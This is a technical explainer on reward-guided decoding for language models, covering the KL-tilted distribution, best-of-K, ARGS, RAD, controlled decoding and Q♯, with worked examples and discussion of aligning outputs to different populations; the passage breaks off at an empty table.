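# Reward-Guided Decoding for Language Models and Rewards for Many Populations

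## What does it mean to steer a language model with a reward while it writes?

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, and its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights set during training. Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods that change what the model writes without changing those weights. They use a reward, a number that measures how good a text is by some standard, to alter which words the model produces. The standard can be general helpfulness, safety, or the preferences of a country, an online community or a single user. In principle, the same model could then serve many groups, with a different reward for each.

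### From logits to text

The pieces are tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a prompt and whatever text exists so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A decoder, the procedure that runs the model, then chooses one. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). Sampling can therefore produce different responses to the same prompt. The decoder appends the chosen token and repeats the process until it chooses a special end marker.

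A token's weight before rescaling is the exponential of its logit, so adding 1 to the logit multiplies the weight by about 2.72. Token-level steering uses this by adding a reward to the logits, which makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, while the base model's scores still affect the result.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*). A language model is therefore also a distribution over complete responses, and most of the theory works with that distribution.

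### Where the reward comes from

Usually from another neural network. People find it hard to give an answer a mark out of ten and much easier to say which of two answers is better, so developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one a human labeller preferred. A reward model then learns scores that account for the choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as

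$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the reward. Equal rewards mean a coin flip. A gap of one point means that labellers should choose the better response 73% of the time, and a gap of two points 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over the pairs, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The network often starts life as a copy of a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

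The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. This makes a reward model's zero point arbitrary. Its scale still matters, and a reward with twice the spread steers a decoder twice as strongly.

One of the two places to apply such preferences is the model's weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model, then updates the language model's weights to increase the reward its outputs receive, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, updates the weights directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

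The alternative to retraining is to keep the weights frozen and intervene during generation. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, explain that a retrained model runs efficiently but leaves little room to change the reward afterwards, whereas an add-on at generation time stays configurable. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, add that developers may have to repeat the retraining for each group of users, which is the drawback that matters most for populations. Keeping the model frozen avoids this retraining, but every response then requires extra computation.

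### The distribution that steering aims at

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the best strategy for a system that maximises only reward is to put all its probability on the single top-scoring response, which eliminates the variety of the original model. They stress that this happens even with a perfect reward. With an imperfect one, the top-scoring text may also be an oddity the reward model never learned to judge.

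The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the base model. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a steered distribution $q$ and a base distribution $p$ over responses $y$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical and grows as $q$ puts weight on responses that $p$ makes rare. The objective is then expected reward minus a KL penalty:

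$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{w}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The guidance weight $w$ sets the exchange rate. At $w = 0$ the penalty is infinite and the base model comes back unchanged, and a large $w$ makes distance cheap. (Papers differ in notation here. Rafailov and colleagues write $1/\beta$ where this formula has $w$, and Mudgal and colleagues write $\lambda$.)

This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Multiply the objective by $w$, which does not move the maximum, and write out the KL term:

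$$w\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p(y)\,e^{w r(y)}}{q(y)}\right]$$

The numerator looks like a distribution except that it does not sum to one. So divide it by its own total, $Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{w r(y)}$, and give the result a name:

$$q_w(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{w r(y)}}{Z}$$

Substituting $Z\,q_w(y)$ for the numerator turns the expression into $\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_w)$. The first term does not depend on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $q = q_w$. This is the tilted distribution, which is the base model's probability for each response multiplied by $e^{w r}$ and rescaled.

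Suppose $w = 1$ and a model can give only three responses to a prompt, with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | $e^{r}$ | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The products add up to $Z = 2.15$. C has the highest reward but does not become the most likely response, because the base model gives it a low probability. Expected reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06 with a KL divergence of 0.30 from the base model, for a net score of 0.77. Always answering C gets the full reward of 2 but has a KL divergence of 2.30, so its net score is −0.30, lower than the unchanged base model's 0.50. If $w$ is raised to 3, C gets 86% of the probability.

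Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and $e^{w r}$ as the evidence. This reading is useful because it separates two kinds of failure. A method can target the wrong distribution because its reward misrepresents what people want, which a better sampler can't fix, or it can have the right target and sample from it badly.

### A sum that nobody can compute

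With three responses, $Z$ is a sum of three terms. A real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible responses of twenty tokens, and computing $Z$ exactly would require scoring every one.

Working token by token has the same problem. Say response A begins with "Yes" while B and C both begin with "Perhaps". The base model opens with "Perhaps" 40% of the time, and the tilted distribution does so 72% of the time. To compute that 72%, a decoder needs the rewards of everything that could follow "Perhaps" before it has written a word. Chittepu and colleagues note that token-level methods do not match this exact next-token distribution, since it requires a sum over all possible continuations. Every practical method approximates the distribution, and the methods differ mostly in how they do it. ARGS applies a reward model to the unfinished text, while controlled decoding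 trains a network to predict the final reward, a quantity known as the value function.

A decoder can also avoid computing $Z$ by only comparing pairs of responses, since $Z$ cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a classical sampling technique. Its decoder writes four full responses and starts from the best. It then cuts the current response at a random block boundary, has the base model rewrite everything after the cut, and scores the new version with a reward model. The new version always replaces the old one if it scores at least as well, and does so with probability $e^{-wd}$ if it scores $d$ points worse. Sometimes accepting a worse version keeps the process from becoming plain reward maximisation. These steps sample from the tilted distribution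 if they run for long enough, but a real decoder stops much earlier.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following, the method raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 8.8 to 44.5 without changing the model's weights. Much of this large gain may come from getting the model to answer at all. Qwen3-8B-Base has had no training as an assistant, and Wang and colleagues explain that such models often continue a prompt as plain text instead of answering it. A model that already behaves like an assistant would probably gain less.

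### Best-of-K

The simplest approximation, usually called best-of-n, samples K complete responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no access to logits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, when no two responses share a reward, best-of-K returns a given response with probability $F^K - G^K$. Here $F$ is the base model's chance of producing a response with that reward or less, and $G$ is its chance of producing one with a lower reward. For the three responses with K = 3, A is returned only if all three samples are A, so its probability is $0.6^3 = 0.22$. C is returned whenever it is sampled at least once, which has probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.27$, and B has the remaining 0.51.

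The tilted distribution gave 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which is clearly different from best-of-3, but the two perform almost alike. Best-of-3 has an expected reward of 1.06, slightly below that of the tilted distribution, and a KL divergence of 0.32, compared with 0.30.

Researchers long computed this KL from a formula, $\log K - (K-1)/K$, which gives 0.43 here instead of 0.32. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. As K grows, best-of-K on the three responses can at most return C every time, at a KL of 2.30, while the formula's value grows without limit. Graphs that use this formula to plot reward against KL can therefore make best-of-K seem to stray further from the base model than it does.

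*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) showed that the output distribution of best-of-K and the tilted distribution converge for long outputs, assuming that tokens are independent of one another, which they are not in real text. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to text where each token depends on recent ones, provided that the reward is a sum of local contributions. The convergence is in KL divergence per token, and it requires K to grow exponentially with length. At a KL budget of 0.1 per token, a 200-token response would need $e^{20}$ samples, or nearly half a billion. The theorem helps to explain why best-of-K does well in experiments, but it does not justify using a K as small as 16.

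*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) states that, for a fixed K, best-of-K is not guaranteed in general to come close to the tilted distribution. The paper instead draws K responses and chooses among them at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{w r}$, rather than always taking the top one. The distance to the tilted distribution then shrinks in proportion to 1/K. On the three-response example, the paper's bound puts the KL divergence from the target within 0.08 for ten samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, strengthening the guidance by raising $w$ from 1 to 10 multiplies the number of samples needed under the simplest version of the bound by about 20,000. A decoder that samples whole responses can only select from what the base model already tends to write.

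The idea of steering a frozen model is older than reward models for chat assistants. In 2019, PPLM (plug and play language models) altered the generation procedure while leaving the model unchanged. GeDi guided generation with a generative discriminator. Both aimed to control attributes such as topic or sentiment. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) is the closest ancestor of the methods that follow because it trained a scorer for partial text and used it to steer a frozen model. Mudgal and colleagues based one of their two variants of controlled decoding on FUDGE.

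### Whose preferences, and which aim

Every reward model reflects the preferences of some population, whether or not anyone chose that population deliberately. Korbak and colleagues observed in 2022 that most RLHF studies had hired their labellers either in the United States alone or in the United States and Southeast Asia. Labellers also disagreed with each other. In two well-known projects, pairs of labellers agreed 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model trained on such data gives each response a single score, which doesn't show how much the labellers disagreed.

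A target population is the group whose preferences or opinions the output should reflect. It can range from one user to a country, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat individuals separately. Predicting one person's taste well is not evidence that a system represents the disagreements within a larger group. Their survey also distinguishes aims that much of the literature conflates, two of which matter most for reward-guided decoding.

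One aim is to steer towards a particular view. Asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets, the model might have the instruction to put access for people with limited mobility first. Success means that the response follows that perspective faithfully and coherently. The other aim is to reproduce the spread of views within a group. If 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are, then repeated answers from the model should fall in those shares. This is distributional alignment. (The survey has a third aim, covering the range of views that people in the group actually support.)

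A model that always gives a country's majority opinion may report that opinion accurately but leave out the 45% who disagree. A model can also match the overall spread of opinion and still be wrong about the groups within it. In an invented example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that swaps the two rates still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

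The reward needed depends on the aim. Let A, B and C now be the three answers about car-free streets, with the base model still at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose 50% of residents favour A, 30% B and 20% C, and a reward model has learned these preferences without error, so that A beats B in a ratio of 50 to 30, and likewise for the other pairs. Tilting the base model by this reward at $w = 1$ gives shares of about 73%, 22% and 5%. These are further from the residents' shares than the base model's were, because the base model already leaned towards A and the reward pushed the same way. That would be progress if the aim were to steer towards the majority view. To match the residents' shares, the reward for each answer must instead be the logarithm of the ratio of the residents' share to the base model's share: −0.18 for A, 0 for B and 0.69 for C, so the residents' least popular answer gets the highest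 reward.

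## How does ARGS use a reward model to choose each token?

At every decoding step, ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) runs a reward model on the text so far plus each token that might come next. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) proposed it as a substitute for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. They criticized PPO as unstable and computationally demanding.

### One step of the algorithm

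The base model first computes its logits as usual, and the decoder keeps only the k most likely next tokens. It appends each of them to the text so far, which gives k texts that differ only in their last token, and the reward model scores all k. Each candidate token $v$ then gets a combined score:

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x) + w \cdot r([x, v])$$

Here $x$ is the prompt plus the text generated so far, $\mathrm{LM}(v \mid x)$ is the base model's output for token $v$, and $[x, v]$ is $x$ with $v$ appended. ARGS-greedy picks the highest-scoring token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

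In the formula, $\mathrm{LM}(v \mid x)$ could be a logit or a log-probability. The released code, deeplearning-wisc's *Alignment as Reward-Guided Search*, uses raw logits. Both lead to the same choice of token, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that all candidates share.

Suppose the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reward model scores the three resulting texts at 0.2, 1.0 and 1.2, and $w = 1.5$.

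| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Reward | 1.5 × reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.21 |
| Second | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.1 | −2.30 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.50 |

The second token has the highest combined score because it does reasonably well under both models, though neither ranks it first. The first token would win at any $w$ below about 0.87, and the third only at a $w$ above about 5.5. With k = 2, the third token could never win because it would not be on the shortlist. So k limits how far a single step can stray from the base model's most probable tokens.

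ARGS-stochastic instead draws a token at random, with probabilities given by the softmax of the scores divided by a temperature $\tau$. A lower temperature gives the top-scoring token a higher probability. At $\tau = 1$, the three tokens have probabilities of 29%, 49% and 22%. At $\tau = 0.7$, the setting in the experiments, the probabilities are 27%, 55% and 18%.

At $\tau = 1$, these probabilities are $p(v)\,e^{w r}$ rescaled to sum to 1, the same form as the tilted distribution. The rescaling requires summing only $k$ terms, because ARGS scores each fragment rather than the finished responses that could follow it. Its reward model was trained only on complete responses, so it may score fragments inaccurately.

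### The experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness

The main test used HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. It has 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples. Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on the preferred responses. From that model they trained a reward model, which scored the preferred response higher in 74.58% of validation pairs. The decoder generated up to 128 tokens per test prompt with $w = 1.5$ and $k = 10$, the values that gave the highest average reward on validation data.

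Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with greedy decoding and three other standard decoders. Top-k sampling draws from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens that together reach a given probability, and contrastive search penalises repetition.

| Decoder | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS-greedy | 6.87 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
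| ARGS-stochastic | 6.56 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Greedy | 5.73 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Top-k sampling | 5.48 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive search | 5.25 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Nucleus sampling | 5.12 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

Diversity is high when a response repeats few of its two-, three- and four-word sequences. Coherence is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the response. ARGS-greedy's responses are less repetitive than those from plain greedy decoding but more repetitive than those from the sampling methods, and they are slightly less coherent.

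The main result is a 19.56% rise in average reward over greedy decoding, though the averages in the table give 19.9%. A percentage is an odd measure here because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding ten points to every reward would reduce the same improvement to 7%. The gap of 1.14 points is more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two responses are 1.14 points apart, labellers should choose the higher-scoring one about 76% of the time.

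ARGS also raised the average reward of LLaMA-7B without the fine-tuning, from 3.98 to 5.03. But fine-tuning alone, with ordinary greedy decoding, reached 5.73. ARGS may replace reinforcement learning in this setup, but not the initial training on good answers.

Average reward rises with $w$ up to a point and then falls. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high $w$ favours short-term rewards. The token that makes the fragment score best now can lead to a sentence with no good ending, and ARGS never goes back to change it. The fall cannot come from a reward that measures the wrong thing, because the decoder is trying to raise the same reward that falls. The text stays coherent at $w = 0.5$ and $w = 1$ but becomes less coherent when $w$ is too large. Raising k from 10 to 40 made little difference.

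### The same reward model guides and grades

The 19.56% figure is poor evidence that people would like ARGS's text more, because the same reward model chose the tokens and scored the result. The higher average score shows that the search finds text that the model scores highly. If the reward model overrates long answers, for example, ARGS will produce longer answers and its score will rise. The reward model disagrees with the labellers on a quarter of pairs, so it could easily have errors like this.

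Text generated with ARGS can still be repetitive. In one published example, a model was asked about materials for a winter glove. Under greedy decoding, it replied that it did not understand the question. Under ARGS, it gave a better answer, recommending leather, but then produced seven consecutive sentences that began "They are also".

Khanov and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. They drew 300 test prompts at random and had GPT-4 score two responses to each, from 1 to 10, for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance and accuracy. They randomised the order of the two responses because position can bias GPT-4's scores. ARGS got a higher or equal score in 64.33% of the comparisons with greedy decoding.

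This is better evidence because GPT-4 did not help choose the tokens, so ARGS could not exploit its quirks. Khanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4's verdicts matched human verdicts more than 80% of the time. Still, a 64% win rate, including ties, is more modest than one would expect from the reward gap of 1.14 points.

Greedy decoding is also a weak baseline. ARGS won or tied 62.00% of comparisons against contrastive search, but only 55.33% against nucleus sampling and 54.33% against top-k sampling. The published figures do not separate wins from ties, which matters a lot for the closer comparisons. Top-k sampling won outright in 45.67% of its comparisons, so if more than about 9% were ties, it beat ARGS more often than ARGS beat it. That many ties would not be surprising on a ten-point scale. With 300 prompts, the sampling error is also about six percentage points either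 way. The GPT-4 results support the claim that ARGS improves on greedy decoding for this model, but they don't establish that it improves on ordinary sampling, which needs no reward model.

GPT-4's ratings of general answer quality also can't show whether a response suits a particular population. That would take a judge from the population, or at least data about it.

### Against PPO and DPO

The second set of experiments used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which has 349,000 training examples, each a Reddit-style prompt with two responses. The models were even smaller, with OPT-1.3b and OPT-2.7b (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) as base models and OPT-125m and OPT-350m (125 and 350 million) as reward models. Khanov and colleagues tested on 1,000 random prompts, with $w = 2$ and $k = 10$.

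This design partly avoids the circularity. OPT-350m scored all the responses, including those guided by OPT-125m, and ARGS still beat greedy decoding, so the gain is not specific to one network. However, both reward models were trained on the same preference data, so they probably share many of its biases.

On OPT-1.3b, ARGS also came out slightly ahead of the two main ways of retraining the model:

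| Method | Changes the model's weights | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | No | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | Yes | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | Yes | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

Khanov and colleagues call ARGS's reward comparable to PPO's, which seems right for a difference of 0.10. Scoring the two with this reward model is fairly even-handed, because PPO trained against the same model that guided ARGS. DPO never used it, which may partly explain DPO's lower score. PPO and DPO each trained for only one epoch, and PPO used the default settings of a public training package, so more training or careful tuning might have improved either result. In a separate GPT-4 comparison with PPO, ARGS won or tied 72.33% of the time.

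The table supports the conclusion that guidance during decoding, which uses no reinforcement learning, can match a basic PPO run on a small model. These 2024 results come from models that were already small at the time, and they may not carry over to the much stronger assistants of 2026. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reran ARGS on a newer model and found that strong guidance raised the reward but made GPT-4's evaluations of the outputs less favorable.

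ARGS is still a common point of comparison. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) includes ARGS-greedy as a baseline, with k = 25. *Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models* reports that its search method, DARWIN, outperforms both ARGS and best-of-K on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, another benchmark for assistants.

### What each token costs

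For each token, ARGS runs the base model once and the reward model k times. A 128-token response with k = 10 therefore requires 1,280 reward scores, whereas best-of-K requires one per complete response.

The released code speeds up this scoring in two ways. It scores the $k$ candidates together in one batch, since they differ only in their last token. It also caches the reward model's internal calculations for the text so far, so the reward model only has to process the new token at the next step. Khanov and colleagues show that, with this caching, total work grows as $k m^2$ for a text of $m$ tokens, compared with $m^2$ for ordinary decoding.

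They measured the actual slowdown on OPT-2.7b. With k = 10, a response took 1.9 times as long as with greedy decoding, in exchange for a 6.8% higher reward. That multiple depends heavily on the size of the reward model. A rough estimate of the computation, relative to plain decoding, is

$$1 + k \times \frac{\text{size of reward model}}{\text{size of base model}}$$

For OPT-2.7b, this gives about 1.5 with the smaller reward model and 2.3 with the larger one, so the measured 1.9 is about as expected. In the HH-RLHF experiment, the reward model was as big as the base model, and the estimate is 11. Running the candidates in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation. Wang, Lin and colleagues, who also used a reward model about the size of the base model, measured 29.5 seconds per response at k = 10 and 54.7 seconds at k = 20.

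### RAD trains its reward model on every prefix

Deng and Raffel (2023) developed a very similar decoder, *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), at about the same time. RAD also takes the k most likely tokens, adds the reward times a weight to their logits and applies the softmax function. This is the same rule as ARGS-stochastic at a temperature of 1. RAD's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it needs much larger weights than ARGS, from 10 to several hundred.

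The important difference is in how the reward model learns. Deng and Raffel started with texts that carried a numerical label, such as a comment with a toxicity of 0.8, and trained the reward model to predict that label after every token of the text. For a text of $l$ tokens with label $\hat r$ and predictions $r_1, \dots, r_l$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

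The factor $t$ gives later errors more weight. In a twenty-token comment, the prediction after the last token has twenty times the weight of the prediction after the first, when only one token of the comment is available.

An opening such as "You are such a" can lead to an insult or a compliment. Because RAD trains its reward model with squared error, the prediction that minimises the loss is the average label of the training texts that begin that way. The model therefore learns to forecast the label of a full text from a fragment, which ARGS's reward model is not trained to do. However, the forecast reflects how people continued the fragment in the training data, and the base model may continue it differently.

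RAD's reward model is one-directional, so its representation of a token does not depend on later tokens. Adding a token leaves the earlier representations valid, and RAD can store and reuse them. Deng and Raffel calculate that this reduces the number of tokens the reward model must process from the order of $k m^2$ to $k m$, where $k$ is the number of candidates at each step and $m$ is the number of new tokens. With ten candidates and 128 new tokens, that is 1,280 tokens instead of about 83,000, excluding the prompt. ARGS also reuses earlier computation, so caching does not distinguish the two methods in practice.

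Deng and Raffel tested RAD on narrower goals than helpfulness. In one experiment, they steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text, using GPT-2 Small as the reward model and prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. They sampled 25 short continuations per prompt and scored them with Perspective API, an outside toxicity classifier. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 25.7% to 0.5% at k = 20 and a weight of 100. Perplexity, which is higher when a larger model assigns the text a lower probability, rose only from 11.3 to 13.7. At a weight of 300, the chance fell to 0.1%, but perplexity reached 20 and the text became more repetitive.

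The separate classifier makes this test more independent than one that scores text with the same reward model that guided it. The sentiment experiment is less independent because its reward model and the classifier used for scoring were both trained on SST-2, a set of labelled film reviews. Given negative prompts, unguided GPT-2 Large almost never produced a positive continuation, while RAD did so 44% of the time at k = 20 and a weight of 30, about as often as a model retrained with PPO.

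Deng and Raffel estimate that RAD with k = 20 multiplies computation by 3.4 on GPT-2 Large, but by only 1.03 on LLaMA 65B with the same small reward model. However, steering was less effective on the LLaMA models. At a weight of 100, the average toxicity of the worst continuation fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on GPT-2 Large, but only from 0.34 to 0.23 on LLaMA 65B.

Deng and Raffel think the cause may be that GPT-2 and LLaMA divide text into tokens differently, which could distort the reward model's scores. They recommend a small reward model from the same family as the base model. The ARGS code requires both models to use the same tokenizer, the component that divides the text. A developer who has paid for a community's reward model may therefore need a new one after switching to another family of base models.

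## How does controlled decoding predict the reward of an unfinished response?

ARGS and RAD use reward models that have not learned how the base model would finish a text. Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding trains a separate network, called a prefix scorer, to estimate the average final reward an unfinished response would get if the base model wrote the rest. This average is called the value function.

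### The value function and the token-level objective

For a prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of a response, $y^t$, the value function is

$$V(x, y^t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim p}\,[\,r(x, y^t, \text{rest})\,]$$

where $p$ is the base model. Once the response reaches its end marker, nothing remains to predict and the value equals the reward.

In the introduction's example, responses A, B and C have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A begins with "Yes", and B and C begin with "Perhaps". After "Yes", the reward is always 0, so the value is 0. After "Perhaps", the base model produces B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25, so the value is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25.

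At each step the decoder looks for a next-token distribution $\pi$ that raises this value without moving far from the base model:

$$\max_\pi \; w\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}[V(x, y^t, z)] - V(x, y^t)\big) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The term in brackets is the advantage, the expected gain over letting the base model choose the next token. (The base model's own advantage is zero, because the values of its possible next tokens average out to the value of the current prefix.) This problem has the same form as the one for whole responses, so the same derivation solves it:

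$$\pi(z) \propto p(z \mid x, y^t)\; e^{\,w V(x, y^t, z)}$$

The rescaling now needs a sum over the vocabulary, which a decoder can compute, instead of one over every possible response. With $w = 1$, "Yes" has a weight of 0.6 and "Perhaps" has 0.4 × $e^{1.25}$, or 1.40, so "Perhaps" gets 70% of the probability. The tilted distribution gives it 72%. The difference isn't due to rounding, and it can get much larger.

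### Two ways to train the prefix scorer

Computing the value function exactly would require every possible completion, so the scorer has to learn it from examples. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), for example, trained classifiers to predict, from any prefix of a text, whether the finished text would have some attribute. In one test, the decoder had to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a second line that rhymed and had exactly ten syllables. When the first line ended in "fear", it had written seven syllables and could have added "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first so that "clear" would be the tenth syllable. The method succeeded on 44% of couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the unguided model.

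CD-FUDGE applies this to rewards. The base model writes a full response to each training prompt, the reward model scores it, and every prefix of the response gets that score as its target:

$$L_F = \frac{1}{2} \sum_t \big(V_\theta(x, y^t) - r(x, y)\big)^2$$

Each target is noisy. In the example, the target for "Perhaps" is 1 in three-quarters of the samples and 2 in the rest. As in RAD, minimizing the squared error moves the scorer's prediction toward their average, 1.25, which is the value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the gradient of this loss is, on average, the same as it would be with the true value function as the target, and that training converges to the right answer under some regularity conditions. The proof requires the responses to be sampled from the base model.

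CD-Q, the other variant, uses the Bellman identity. The value of a prefix equals the average value one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

$$V(x, y^t) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, y^t)\, V(x, y^t, z)$$

CD-Q trains the scorer to make the left side match the right. It computes the right side with the current scorer and holds it fixed during each update. At the end marker, it uses the actual reward instead. Information about the reward therefore spreads backwards from the ends of responses to their beginnings. Once the scorer has learned to score B as 1 and C as 2, the target for "Perhaps" is 1.25 every time.

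So CD-Q's targets are less noisy, but they depend on the scorer's own estimates, and errors on later prefixes carry over to earlier ones. The training responses can come from an existing dataset, but training still requires the base model's next-token probabilities.

### Steering by token or by block

The token-level decoder uses the formula above directly. One call to the prefix scorer returns a value for every possible next token, and the decoder adds $w$ times these values to the logits, then samples. ARGS instead scores a batch of $k$ separate texts. *Length Value Model* (2026), which trains a value function for response length, also scores its candidates in a single call, which took 32 to 34 milliseconds for two, three or five candidates.

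Mudgal and colleagues also propose blockwise best-of-K. The base model generates K continuations of M tokens each, the prefix scorer rates them, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest score. The decoder repeats this from the end of the kept block until a kept block contains the end marker. If M is large enough to cover the whole response, this becomes ordinary best-of-K with the prefix scorer scoring the responses.

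With K = 6 and M = 32, a 128-token response takes four rounds, and the base model generates 768 tokens in total. Best-of-50 would require 6,400. The user can also start reading after the first 32 tokens, whereas best-of-K can't show anything until it has finished and compared all the responses.

The blockwise decoder has no guidance weight. Its strength depends on K and on the number of blocks, and Mudgal and colleagues use an upper bound on its KL divergence from the base model:

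$$\left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right) \times \text{number of blocks}$$

This is the best-of-K bound from the introduction, counted once per block. Four blocks with K = 6 have a bound of 3.8.

### Why the token-level rule misses the whole-response optimum

Suppose the next token can be A or B, with equal base probabilities. A always leads to a reward of 1, while B leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both tokens have a value of 1, so controlled decoding gives each a probability of 50%.

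The tilted distribution over whole responses doesn't. The probability it gives a token is the total for all the responses that begin with that token, which works out as

$$\pi^*(z) \propto p(z \mid x, y^t)\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,e^{\,w r} \mid x, y^t, z\,]$$

Controlled decoding averages the rewards and then takes the exponential, while the exact rule takes the exponential of each reward before averaging. At $w = 1$, the exact rule gives A a factor of $e \approx 2.72$ and B a factor of $(1 + e^2)/2 \approx 4.19$, so B has a probability of 61%. At $w = 3$, B's probability rises to 91%, while controlled decoding still gives 50/50.

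B should be worth more, even though its average reward is the same, because the decoder will keep steering after it chooses B. At the next step, with $w = 1$, it will pick the branch with reward 2 about 88% of the time, for an expected reward of 1.76. Subtracting the KL divergence of that steering, 0.33, gives 1.43, which is the logarithm of 4.19. The value function doesn't account for this steering because it assumes that the base model writes the rest unguided, so it undervalues prefixes that leave good options open. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level formulation is more restrictive than the whole-response one.

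Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, construct a case where this makes controlled decoding fail. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1. The other gives 1 with a probability of 5% and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.05. As $w$ grows, controlled decoding converges on the first branch, with its reward of 0.1, while the exact rule converges on the path with a reward of 1. With weak guidance ($w$ below about 1.4), the exact rule also favours the first branch. They also argue that controlled decoding can end up further from the base model, but their KL figures cover only the first choice. They leave out the divergence of $\log 20$, or 3.0, that the exact rule adds by then selecting the 5% path.

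Their own decoder, Q♯, uses the exact rule. Its network predicts the whole distribution of final rewards, from which the decoder can compute $\mathbb{E}[e^{wr}]$ for any $w$ without retraining. They compared it with controlled decoding on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and competition math problems (MATH), where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

| Base model and test | Accuracy: unguided | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL: controlled decoding | Q♯ |
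|---|---|---|---|---|---|
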